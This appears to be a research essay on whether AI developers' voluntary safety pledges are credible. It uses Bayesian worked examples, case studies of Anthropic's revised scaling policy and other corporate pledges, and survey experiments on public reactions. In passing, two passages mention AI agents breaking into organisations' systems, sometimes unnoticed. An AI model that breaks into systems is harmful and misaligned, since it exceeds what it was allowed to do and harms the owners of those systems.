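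Banks' climate pledges had similar results. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021 with support from the United Nations, asked its members to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) studied lending in 19 European countries. Banks that made commitments cut their lending to the sectors they had targeted, but banks without commitments cut theirs by about as much. Someone who looked only at the members would have concluded that the pledges worked. The banks with the most exposure to polluting industries were again among the most eager to join, and joining improved their ratings for environmental responsibility.

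The largest American banks left the alliance between December 2024 and January 2025, as Republican politicians attacked such groups and raised the threat of antitrust cases. Several said they would continue to pursue their own climate goals. The alliance loosened its rules in April 2025 and closed that October. Making the promise jointly had seemed safer because no bank had to act alone, but it also gave every bank a reason to leave when the others did. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment may face the same pressure if the next administration dislikes it.

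Climate policy also offers a more encouraging result. Companies can ask the Science Based Targets initiative, an independent body, to check whether their emissions targets are consistent with international climate goals. Canadian researchers compared eight corporate climate strategies and found that only one, having a target validated this way, coincided with lower emissions from a company's own operations, according to G&A (2026), a consultancy. The link was stronger for companies that had held their targets longer.

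G&A sells help with setting such targets, so it has an interest in the result. The finding is also a correlation, and companies that already planned to cut emissions are more likely to submit a target for outside approval because they expect to pass. If that explains the whole correlation, validation still helps observers identify serious companies, though it doesn't make any company more committed. The link's growth over time is consistent with the targets having an effect, but it would also appear if the most committed companies had applied first.

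### What the kept promises have in common

Developers have most reliably kept promises that were easy to keep or that they had other reasons to keep. All sixteen White House signatories described what their models could do, which helps sell them. Self-interest doesn't explain everything, though. The companies averaged only 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, because a company that wants such reports has good reason to advertise the reward. Some companies may prefer not to hear about the weaknesses.

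Whether a firm keeps a promise seems to depend most on what it would have to give up when the promise falls due. OpenAI's researchers reportedly couldn't get the computing power they had been promised when it was scarce. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause as competition increased, but it went ahead with outside evaluators, who take up staff time and may embarrass the company but don't hold back a product. The same people ran Anthropic throughout, so their character is unlikely to explain the difference.

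It also helps if someone outside the company is expecting what was promised. METR knows whether its staff have desks at Anthropic and what they can read. Once Anthropic had named METR, not letting it in would have been awkward, and METR could have told people why. OpenAI's researchers were also waiting for promised computing power, but they worked for the company that owed it to them, and Leike spoke publicly only as he left.

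Precise wording has a less certain effect on whether firms keep their pledges. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge even though it was more explicit than most, and xAI missed an exact deadline it had set itself. In both cases, precision clearly made the departure from the pledge easy to see. Anthropic had also spelled out what employee-like access for evaluators meant before Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, so two days after OpenAI announced its programme, NPR could report how the terms fell short.

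These features often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. A promise to publish a report is precise, easy to keep and easy to check, while a promise to pause a dangerous model is hard to keep and relies on the company's own judgement. It is more informative to compare companies that made the same promise under different conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI are now one such pair, and the first reports from their evaluators should show whether the difference in access affects what the evaluators find.

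## How far an observer should update

An observer can use the share of past promises that AI developers kept as a rough starting estimate of the chance that they will keep a new one. With a few guesses about how companies behave, the observer can then use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how much to change that estimate when a company signs, refuses to sign, delivers or backs out.

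### A worked example

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that a company is committed are the probability that it is committed divided by the probability that it is an opportunist. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence from a committed company, divided by the probability of seeing it from an opportunist. If both types are equally likely to produce it, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

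Suppose a government invites every AI developer to promise that outsiders will test each major model before release. The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Committed companies | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all developers | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of signing | 95% | 70% |
| Chance of doing the testing | 90% | 30% |

Committed companies sometimes fail to do what they promised because of emergencies or staff mistakes, and opportunists sometimes test because it suits them. We assume for now that signing doesn't affect what any company does.

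The odds that a developer is committed start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. A signature has a likelihood ratio of 95/70, about 1.36, so it raises the odds to 0.58, a probability of about 37 per cent. Counting companies gives the same result. Out of 1,000 developers, 285 committed ones and 490 opportunists sign, so about 37 per cent of the 775 signers are committed.

The chance that a company will do the testing rises even less, from 48 per cent for a developer picked at random (0.30 × 90 + 0.70 × 30) to 52 per cent for one that has signed. A legislator who would leave testing to the companies only if at least 60 per cent of them followed through should still want a law after they sign.

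### When a company refuses

5 per cent of committed companies refuse to sign, compared with 30 per cent of opportunists. The likelihood ratio is one sixth, so a refusal lowers the probability that a company is committed from 30 to about 7 per cent. The chance that it will do the testing falls from 48 to 34 per cent.

An observer learns more from a refusal than from a signature because refusals are rarer. The observer's probabilities after a signature and after a refusal, weighted by how often each happens, must average to the original 30 per cent. Because 775 of the 1,000 companies sign, a signature could raise the probability to only 39 per cent, even if every company that refused were an opportunist.

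The drop to 7 per cent depends on committed companies almost always signing when they get the chance, but real refusals are harder to interpret. Microsoft and Amazon sent their leaders to the White House in September 2026 but did not sign the Joint Commitment. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pitched the agreement at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it. A committed company might not want to sign a rival's text or might think its own policies already went further. If 20 per cent of committed companies would refuse for reasons like these, a refusal lowers the probability only to 22 per cent. Apple did not attend, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. If nobody offered Apple the text, its missing signature is no evidence about its intentions.

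Signing a very strict promise can count against a company. Suppose the government asks developers to promise to stop all training if a test fails, with no exceptions. A committed company, which takes promises seriously, may hesitate, while an opportunist that expects no penalty for breaking its word can sign at once. If 60 per cent of committed companies sign and 80 per cent of opportunists do, a signature lowers the probability that a company is committed from 30 to 24 per cent.

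### When the promise falls due

A year later, a company that signed releases a major model, and the observer learns whether outsiders tested it first. Committed companies keep the promise 90 per cent of the time and opportunists 30 per cent. A committed company is therefore three times as likely to keep it, so a kept promise raises the probability that the company is committed from 37 to about 64 per cent. A committed company is one seventh as likely as an opportunist to break the promise (10 per cent against 70), so a broken promise lowers the probability from 37 to about 8 per cent.

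Given these beliefs, the observer should put the chance of testing the next major model at 68 per cent for a company that kept its promise and 35 per cent for one that broke it. The legislator who required 60 per cent now has a reason to treat the two companies differently, which the signatures alone didn't provide.

### If signing changes what companies do

So far, signing has only helped the observer sort companies. But in several of the laboratory experiments, making a promise also made people more likely to keep it. Suppose that opportunists who sign now do the testing 40 per cent of the time instead of 30, perhaps because staff remind managers of the promise. A company that has signed then has a 58 per cent chance of following through.

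The updated estimate is about 10 points higher than the original 48 per cent. Roughly four of those points come from selection, since committed companies are more likely to sign. The other six come from changed behaviour.

A researcher who compared companies that signed with companies that refused would find that 58 per cent of those that signed do the testing, against 34 per cent of those that refused. Selection accounts for 18 of those 24 points, so the difference is much larger than the pledge's effect. Among the 1,000 developers, the pledge leads 49 extra companies to test their models.

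The more often a pledge gets opportunists to test, the less an observer can learn about a company's type when it keeps the pledge. If opportunists test 40 per cent of the time, seeing a company keep its promise should raise an observer's estimate of the probability that it is the committed type to 57 per cent instead of 64. A government that cares mainly about testing should be happy with this tradeoff, but an investor trying to find the most trustworthy company may not be.

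Signing can also make companies behave worse. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved more slowly than other companies, possibly because membership protected them from criticism. If signing lowered the opportunists' rate of testing from 30 to 20 per cent, a company that signed would have a 46 per cent chance of testing. That is lower than the 48 per cent chance for a random developer before anyone signed, even though the signature would still be mild evidence of commitment.

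### Changing the other assumptions

The following table changes one feature at a time from the original example, in which signing doesn't affect conduct. In the row for a promise that is easy to keep, committed companies keep it 99 per cent of the time and opportunists 95 per cent. In the row for one that is hard to keep, the rates are 60 and 5 per cent.

| | Committed, given a signature | Chance of follow-through | Committed, if the promise is kept | Committed, if it is broken |
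|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 37% | 52% | 64% | 8% |
| Every company signs | 30% | 48% | 56% | 6% |
| The promise is easy to keep | 37% | 96% | 38% | 10% |
| Nobody can see what happens | 37% | 52% | 37% | 37% |
| The promise is expensive to keep | 37% | 25% | 87% | 20% |

When every company signs, an observer learns nothing from the signatures and has to wait until the promise falls due. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a signal's meaning changes once people reward it. An observer should therefore revise any estimates made in 2023 of the chances of signing before interpreting a signature from 2026. A universal pledge could still do some good. If signing raised the opportunists' rate of testing to 40 per cent, 55 per cent of all companies would follow through instead of 48 per cent.

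When a company makes a safety promise that is easy to keep, an observer can reliably expect it to do what it promised, but learns almost nothing about how committed it is to safety overall. The observer learns much more if the company breaks the promise than if it keeps it, because a committed company has hardly any reason to break it. Even then, the observer should consider whether someone forgot.

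If nobody can see whether a company has kept its promise, the probability stays at 37 per cent indefinitely. The Joint Commitment comes close to this case because, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports, companies don't have to publish their audit results. The article also reports that some of the organisations whose systems AI models broke into that summer never noticed, so even the victims of a failed safeguard may be unable to report it.

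Outsiders usually see only some breaches. If they would notice one in three, a year without bad news raises the probability that a company is committed from 37 to 42 per cent, whereas a confirmed test would justify 64 per cent. Observers who assume that a company with no reported breaches has kept its commitment will therefore trust companies too much, especially the most secretive ones.

Vague wording can hide a breach, just as secrecy can. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of security agreements with foreign investors argues that the most important parts of the Joint Commitment are unfalsifiable. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the four layers of controls, and they use "will" only when they agree to meet regularly. This reading is a little harsh, because the signatories also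 commit to the measures whether or not they become law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But the agreement doesn't define "robust" controls, so even an observer with full access to a company might struggle to tell whether it had complied.

### Ten cheap promises and one expensive one

A company's record of keeping every promise is weak evidence that it is trustworthy if those promises were all easy to keep. Suppose a company that signed the testing pledge also keeps ten easy promises, each of which committed companies keep 99 per cent of the time and opportunists keep 95 per cent of the time. Each kept promise has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, and all ten together have a ratio of about 1.5, which raises the probability that the company is committed from 37 to 47 per cent.

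The company now promises to hold back a valuable model if its safeguards fall short. Committed companies keep a promise this expensive 60 per cent of the time, and opportunists 5 per cent. The company's record of ten promises kept out of ten raises the chance that it will keep this one only from 25 to 31 per cent, so an observer would be wrong to treat the record as making that nearly certain.

If the company had instead kept one hard promise, the probability that it is committed would be 87 per cent, and its chance of keeping another would be 53 per cent. Keeping one hard promise is therefore stronger evidence of commitment than keeping ten easy ones. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for about half of what they checked, but many of their questions concerned things that were easy for companies to do, which is a reason to be cautious about the finding.

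The calculation assumes that past promises matter only as evidence of the company's type. A good record may also show that a company has competent staff and working procedures, which would help it keep harder promises. That is a fair reason to raise the estimate a few points above 31 per cent, though procedures don't reduce what a company loses by delaying a release.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, as recalling that AI companies have reneged every time an expensive safety promise came due. Yudkowsky allows one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind so he could sell it to Google with an ethics board. Yudkowsky expected the companies to fail, and he doesn't give a list of cases that others could check. His recollection is still relevant, because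 an observer who wants to predict whether a company will pause should look at what companies did when pausing was expensive, even if there are only a handful of cases.

Assigning a company a single "type" is also too simple. In its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance although it lost government business as a result. At about the same time, it withdrew its promise to pause. Its leaders may care more about those restrictions than about pausing, or they may think the restrictions do good and the promise to pause no longer does. Either way, an observer should be careful about using a company's conduct on one subject to predict its conduct on another. It also helps to distinguish, as Zvi does, between a company taking a stand today and taking a promised stand later, which he has less hope for.

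### Whether unenforced pledges deserve any weight

Shortly after the Seoul summit of 2024, the Center for AI Safety argued that campaigners were putting too much effort into voluntary safety policies. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can compel a company to keep a voluntary pledge.
2. A company can break one without serious repercussions.
3. Pressure to make a profit can erode safety practices even at companies with the best intentions.
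4. The pledges don't protect companies enough against that pressure.
5. Binding laws are therefore necessary, and voluntary policies don't deserve most of the movement's political energy.

The Center did not claim that pledges are worthless. It regarded them as one useful layer of protection among several.

A commenter with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries accepted that binding legislation would be much stronger, but called premise 2 an oversimplification. A company that abandons a pledge may face claims of deceptive advertising and, if it is publicly traded, of misleading shareholders. Large organisations also create teams and procedures more easily than they remove them, so a pledge can outlast the enthusiasm that produced it.

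Some of this has become more plausible since 2024. Anthropic now has public shareholders. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices and may compel testimony and documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC's chairman is also vice-chair of a White House group that is considering how to apply existing liability laws to AI companies. None of this shows that a broken safety pledge will lead to a penalty, since the investigation followed a series of break-ins by AI agents. But if documents become public, observers may learn about broken pledges they would otherwise have missed.

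The evidence on procedures is mixed. OpenAI dissolved its team for controlling very intelligent AI less than a year after setting it up, but Anthropic took a long time to change its policy on pausing. Zvi reports that Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said staff could see early discussion of the new version in January 2025, 13 months before the company published it.

In the worked example, the reader's objections are reasons to raise the opportunists' rate of follow-through, perhaps from 30 to 40 per cent. Premise 3 concerns committed companies. If profit pressure lowers their rate from 90 to 60 per cent and the opportunists' rate stays at 30, the chance that a company that has signed will follow through falls from 52 to 41 per cent. The reader's reply doesn't really answer this premise, because the profit from releasing a leading model can outgrow the legal and reputational costs of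 breaking a pledge.

Companies may stop making pledges if campaigners respond to each one by dismissing it and asking for something else. That is a reasonable concern about how to treat companies, but it gives an observer no reason to believe a pledge more than the evidence justifies. A campaigner can thank a company for signing and still put the chance of follow-through at 52 per cent. It would be better to save the warmest thanks for companies that keep their pledges, because generous praise for signing attracts opportunists and makes signatures less informative.

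In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford takes a position between the two. He wrote from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where companies were publishing the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. He argues that voluntary practices often come before good laws, and that legislators may write a bad rule if nobody has tried it in practice first. For example, airlines adopted safety standards through industry associations, and American regulators later built on them.

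Wildeford agrees with the reader that breaking a pledge can have consequences, because the public may be outraged and governments may step in, but he says this threat works only if people pay attention. In the example, the opportunists' rate of follow-through therefore depends on how many observers are checking.

He also describes a legal route by which a pledge can matter even if the company was insincere. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for a known danger and experts endorse the practice, a developer that skipped the test may lose a lawsuit, whether or not it signed anything. Signatures alone aren't enough for this, because the practice has to become common. Such lawsuits also usually come after someone has been harmed.

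That delay matters because Wildeford accepts most of the Center's worries. He thinks that competition puts companies in a prisoner's dilemma, that AI may advance faster than voluntary standards can become law, and that some failures would leave no second chance. He notes that a dam collapse in 1911 led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but no one could have passed it if the collapse had killed everyone. He recommends welcoming voluntary commitments as a first step and preparing stronger measures. A commenter on his article warned that pledges could do net harm by giving people a false sense of safety. In the example, this would happen if legislators heard that a company had signed and treated its 52 per cent chance of follow-through as 90 per cent.

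Part of the disagreement probably comes from different starting points. Suppose a cynic thinks that 10 per cent of developers are committed to safety and an optimist thinks that 70 per cent are, but they agree on how likely committed and uncommitted developers are to sign a promise and to keep it. After a company signs, the cynic's estimate that it is committed rises to 13 per cent and the optimist's to 76. They have reacted to the signature in the same way but still disagree about the company. The cynic's estimate would then rise to 31 per cent on seeing the company keep its promise, and the optimist's would fall to the same figure on seeing the company break it. A few visible tests of whether companies keep their promises can therefore do more to settle the dispute than additional signatures can.

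The Center is right that a signature deserves little weight. Its case is strongest for promises to pause or withhold a model, where breaking the promise may be worth billions. The reader's reply is more convincing for promises such as publishing reports and admitting evaluators, because the embarrassment and legal risk of breaking them may well hurt a company more than keeping them would.

### Whether an honest revision is a breach

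The example has treated every promise as either kept or broken, but companies also revise promises. When Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said the new version came from more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, argues that companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments wisely.

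Whether this was a breach depends partly on what the company had led people to believe. The earlier policy always allowed for revisions. It also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Zvi points out that the new policy goes further, because Anthropic could now reach that level first.

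On the other side, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Thomas disputes one of the critics' examples, but he concedes that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He includes himself among those who acted poorly. His admission deserves weight because he works for Anthropic and supports the new policy.

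For an observer who wants to know whether a promised safeguard will be there when it matters, a revised commitment counts as a failure, even if the company was honest about revising it. A legislator who voted against a law in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to pause lost the same protection as if the company had quietly ignored its policy. Anyone calculating how often companies keep expensive promises should therefore count withdrawn ones as not kept.

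The observer also needs to judge what the revision reveals about the company, which means estimating how often each type of company would revise a promise openly and how often it would break one quietly. The next table breaks down the expensive case above, again with invented numbers. Because the company has signed, the probability that it is committed starts at 37 per cent.

| What the company does | Chance if committed | Chance if an opportunist | Committed, given this conduct |
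|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | 60% | 5% | 87% |
| Openly revises it in advance | 30% | 35% | 33% |
| Quietly breaks it | 10% | 60% | 9% |

With these numbers, an observer should barely change their view of the company's character after an open revision, but should think much worse of it after a quiet breach. This supports Zvi's view that Anthropic deserved thanks for announcing the change before it had to act on the old rule, but still had to answer for breaking a promise people had relied on. Habryka similarly thinks that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold it accountable for breaking its promise.

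The details of a revision can change the estimate considerably. If opportunists would make a given revision twice as often as committed companies, seeing it lowers the probability that the company is committed to 23 per cent. That ratio may be right when a company removes a rule just before the rule would have blocked a release, or when the stated reason for the revision was already true on the day the company signed. Revisions that sometimes make a policy stricter suggest that the company is learning, whereas an opportunist's revisions would only remove burdensome rules.

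It is another good sign when a company changes the text of a commitment before it changes its conduct. Wildeford describes a case at Google where the conduct may have changed first. After employee protests in 2018, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021 it took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, which Wildeford reads as a move back towards national security work. Some employees lost their jobs after protesting against the contract. Google removed the commitment from its principles only in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford accepts that the change may have been justified. But if Google's conduct had already changed by 2021, observers spent years relying on a promise that no longer described the company's plans.

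The same concern applies to the 13 months between the first internal discussion of Anthropic's new policy and its publication. Zvi quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued that Anthropic used the old commitments to recruit safety-minded staff and dismiss critics. Thomas agreed that they played some part in recruitment. Companies need time to debate a change, and drafting one doesn't mean they have decided to make it. But someone who accepted a job at Anthropic in late 2025 because of the promise to pause would have wanted to know that colleagues were already drafting its replacement.

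A company can reduce this problem by stating its conditions when it makes the promise. If Anthropic had written in 2023 that it would pause only if its main competitors did, fewer people would have relied on the promise, and the company would have had less to withdraw. A company that revises a promise can also show good faith in a way that is harder to fake. In Rosenstock's model, players who have let a partner down can apologise and ask to cooperate again. Cooperation survives when an apology requires a sacrifice or is difficult to fake, provided that the players meet repeatedly and some are willing to accept apologies at first. An AI developer might make such an apology by replacing a withdrawn promise with one that binds it immediately, such as giving outside evaluators the right to publish what they find.

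## How audiences react to voluntary commitments

Researchers have studied how voters and legislators react to companies' promises, mostly through survey experiments about environmental and farm-animal pledges. The best-known study found that even modest voluntary programmes reduce support for regulation. Later studies found almost no effect, or a small increase in support.

### Pledges about tuna, cars and plastic

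Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, surveyed three groups that might demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Some of the activists were members, donors or email subscribers of the Audubon Society, an American bird-conservation group. Of these, 2,374 completed the survey in late 2013. Other activists had signed an online petition asking Congress to act on climate change, though only about one in six of those emailed clicked through to the survey.

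On each issue, participants read brief arguments for and against a strict rule. They then said whether the government should adopt it, should not, or that they didn't know. Next, the survey asked them to suppose that every company in the industry had agreed to a voluntary step, and repeated the question. Another scenario had only half the companies agreeing. The step itself was either modest or ambitious:

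| Proposed rule | Modest step | Ambitious step |
|---|---|---|
| Ban sales of bluefin tuna | Stop fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | Stop fishing in 40% |
| Require new cars to get 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | Reach 40 miles per gallon | Reach 50 |
| Ban genetically modified foods | Label them from 2020 | Label them from 2014 |
| Ban neonicotinoid insecticides, which can harm bees | Train farmers to use them safely | Also refuse to sell them for crops that attract bees |
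| Ban plastic food and drink containers | Use 30% recycled plastic | Use 70% |
| Ban wind turbines where birds might be at risk | Cut bird deaths by 25% | Cut them by 60% |

Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want the strict rule, most clearly when every company took part. Malhotra and colleagues had reported the effect in a 2017 draft only when nearly all companies joined, so they were a little more cautious in the published version about where the effect stops. If they are right, an industry that wants to avoid regulation may gain more by recruiting its last few companies than by making harder promises.

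People who changed their answers hadn't necessarily been fooled. A car driven 12,000 miles a year uses 300 gallons of petrol at 40 miles per gallon, 240 at 50 and 200 at 60. If new cars would otherwise get 40 miles per gallon, requiring 60 saves 100 gallons a year per car. If every carmaker has already moved to 50, the same rule saves only 40 gallons. Someone who had thought the rule was barely worth its cost could then reasonably decide that it wasn't.

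This reasoning works only if the companies do what they agreed to do, and Malhotra and colleagues told participants to assume they would. The question about cars, for example, began "If all car companies take these steps". The experiment therefore measured how people respond to a programme that companies carry out. An unenforced pledge should reduce support for regulation less, because companies may not keep it, but participants had no chance to express that doubt.

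Five of the six proposed rules were also bans, and the survey offered no milder alternative. A person who stopped supporting a ban on plastic containers might still have wanted a law requiring recycled plastic. Similarly, someone who stops supporting a ban on training powerful AI models after reading the companies' pledges may still want the government to require testing.

### Coca-Cola, Walmart and cage-free eggs

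In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill tested how people react to real corporate pledges on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. Their two randomised studies had more than 2,800 participants, in samples designed to represent the American population.

In the first study, some participants read about Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste and others did not. Some also learned that Coca-Cola supported or opposed a law requiring a refundable deposit on plastic bottles. The company had done both, in different places. The promises made Coca-Cola seem more moral and more credible, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the law and didn't make people more likely to follow the company's advice about it.

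For the second study, Kim and colleagues chose conditions in which opinions should shift easily. They asked about neonicotinoid insecticides because few people have firm views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that topic. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees. To make the efforts more credible, the researchers included support from the environmental group Friends of the Earth.

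People who read about Walmart supported regulation more than people who had not, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. When the same people answered before and after reading, their support rose by about 5 points. The larger second figure suggests that asking people twice may exaggerate how much they change their minds, which could also have enlarged the effects in the earlier experiment.

The small rise in support for regulation seems to have come from two opposing reactions. After reading about Walmart's efforts, people thought the company was less likely to oppose new rules, and this belief went with more support for the rules. They also thought somebody was already solving the problem, which went with less support. The links between these beliefs and support are correlations, because Kim and colleagues randomised what people read, not what they concluded from it. But they would explain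 why a pledge can affect people's opinions in several ways and still hardly change their overall support for regulation.

In two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) also found that corporate announcements can increase support for legislation. The effect depended on people's politics. According to Kim and colleagues, the increase was moderate, and strongest among conservatives. Perhaps people who distrust regulation take a large company's decision to stop using eggs from caged hens as a sign that a law requiring the change wouldn't ruin businesses.

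### Why the experiments disagree

The most obvious difference is how many companies made the pledge. People have some reason to think regulation is less necessary when a whole industry acts. But when only Walmart acts, its competitors can carry on as before, and Walmart's example suggests that they could afford to change. If this explanation is right, both sets of results could be correct.

It doesn't explain everything, because Kim and colleagues also repeated the whole-industry scenario and found no effect in their full sample. Among participants who passed a comprehension check, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, and the evidence for that drop was marginal.

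Some shrinkage was likely because the repeat test used the issue with the largest original effect. Chance usually inflates the largest of several estimates, so a second attempt tends to produce a smaller one even when the effect is real. The second survey also took place years later, when news about corporate responsibility was common and many participants may already have assumed that companies were doing something.

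For the general public, the later experiments are more informative because they used real companies and the kinds of law that legislators were debating. An industry-wide AI pledge probably reduces public demand for regulation slightly, if at all, and a pledge by one developer may increase it. Malhotra and colleagues found that officials reacted too, but Kim and colleagues surveyed only the public and say that their results offer little evidence about lobbying. A pledge that hardly affects voters could still give a legislator a reason, or an excuse, to delay a bill.

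### When critics call a pledge hollow

Pledges usually attract criticism, and *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested the effects of that criticism. Greenwashing means exaggerating or inventing environmental achievements. In late 2019, 2,112 Swiss adults answered questions about either plastic packaging in shops or emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020. A third read the same promises, followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of misleading the public.

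The accusation damaged the companies' credibility. People who read it rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than people who read the neutral text. They were also more inclined to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' economic interest.

Yet people who read the accusation as well as the promises were hardly more likely to want regulation than people who read only the promises. Support for drastically reducing plastic or emissions by law did not differ significantly between the groups. Support for compulsory public reports was 0.16 points higher among those who read the accusation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the packaging study, many people already favoured strict rules, which left little room for an increase. Those who read the accusation in that study also put more responsibility on consumers, so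 some may have decided to buy less plastic instead of asking for a law.

These are averages, and the effects differed by political leaning. Among left-leaning people, reading about companies' promises reduced support for regulation, and the accusation only brought support back to about its original level. Among right-leaning people, the accusation tended to increase support. Kolcava thinks this is because right-leaning people had expected better of companies, so they learned more from the criticism. The comparison is exploratory because researchers can't assign people their politics.

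Critics of AI developers may therefore persuade the public that a pledge is hollow without creating much new demand for a law. Kolcava recommends relying on organised pressure, such as petitions and campaigns, because broad public opinion changes so little.

### Hypocrites and people who admit it

Breaking a promise is different from making a hollow one, and people judge some broken promises very harshly. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) propose that anger at hypocrites is a reaction to a false signal. A person who condemns a practice implies that they don't engage in it, so if they do, they have gained a good reputation by misleading others.

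Their experiments support this explanation. Participants thought better of someone who condemned a wrong than of someone who simply claimed not to commit it. When both turned out to have committed it, participants judged the hypocrite more harshly than the direct liar. But they did not think badly of a hypocrite who condemned a practice and admitted to it at the same time. Admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help, so honesty in general can't explain the result.

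Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause partly resembles both cases. It announced the change openly, which should count in its favour. But in the experiments, people who admitted their conduct did so from the start, so they never gained a reputation they didn't deserve. Anthropic had the reputation for more than two years before it withdrew the promise.

Participants in these experiments judged individuals in short, clear stories. To judge a company this way, people have to hear about its promise and then find out that the company broke it.

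### Missed targets that nobody noticed

Audiences often don't react to voluntary commitments. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to reach an emissions target by 2020. About 9 per cent failed, and another 31 per cent stopped reporting on their targets without announcing a result.

Jiang and colleagues found that companies that missed their targets saw no significant change in their share price, the tone of their press coverage, their environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Announcing the targets had earned them more favourable coverage and better ratings. An opportunistic company could therefore gain from making a promise and lose nothing measurable by breaking it.

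The pandemic may have distracted investors and journalists in the year these targets fell due. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than the 1,041 companies with these targets, and reporters follow the developers closely. The press noticed when xAI missed a deadline, for example, but a target that a company quietly drops is harder to report.

Customers may not know that a pledge exists. According to Caputo (2023), a large share of the American public said they supported cage-free pledges by grocery stores, but 56 per cent didn't know whether their own store had made one, and only 19 per cent believed it had. People who do hear of such pledges may not care much. Faunalytics' *Impact Of Corporate Commitments On Public Attitudes* describes online comments on cage-free announcements, many of which were jokes or dismissive remarks. Few people said they would change what they bought.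 Online commenters aren't typical customers, but these commenters could have said they would change their shopping without having to follow through, and most didn't.

C2ES's *Consumer Attitudes on Corporate Climate Action* (2026) is more hopeful. C2ES, an American organisation that promotes climate policy, surveyed the public while companies were abandoning climate targets under political pressure. Its president concluded that "the public is watching" and wants companies to keep reducing their impact. It is easier to believe that the public wants this than that it is watching, because people can sincerely want companies to keep their targets without knowing which ones have dropped them.

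One weakness of the survey experiments is that researchers showed the pledge to every participant. Kolcava even hid the "next" button for 15 seconds to make people read it. Outside a survey, a pledge that most people never hear about can't change many votes.

### Seeing what one expects to see

People who pay attention may still disagree about what a costly act means. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, argue that a signal's cost depends on the observer as well as the signal, whereas theories of signalling usually treat it as a fact about the signal. They ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Costly signals mainly increased trust among the people who needed reassurance least, which pushed opinions further apart.

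Suppose the optimist puts the chance that a developer is committed at 70 per cent and the cynic puts it at 10. The developer then withholds a valuable model. If both think a committed company is four times as likely to do this as an uncommitted one, the optimist's estimate rises to 90 per cent and the cynic's to 31. If the cynic instead dismisses it as publicity that any company would want, only the optimist's estimate rises, and the gap between them grows from 60 points to 80. Something like this may have happened when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, which some people saw as a sacrifice and others as marketing.

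A cynic who reacts this way is sometimes being reasonable, since someone who has watched several companies profit from looking careful has good reason to doubt the next one. Kertzer and colleagues warn against judging whether an act required a sacrifice by whether one already liked the company.

In Switzerland, by contrast, people changed their minds most when the accusation contradicted their views. One possible reason is that left-leaning participants already wanted regulation and had little room to want more. It may also be easier to believe that a company has exaggerated than that an adversary has become trustworthy. Either way, a developer's safety measures will probably impress its supporters more than its critics, even when the measures are expensive.

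### What the public thinks of AI developers

Researchers do not seem to have run a survey experiment testing whether seeing an AI developer's safety pledge makes people trust the company more or want less regulation. The evidence consists of polls and of studies on related questions.

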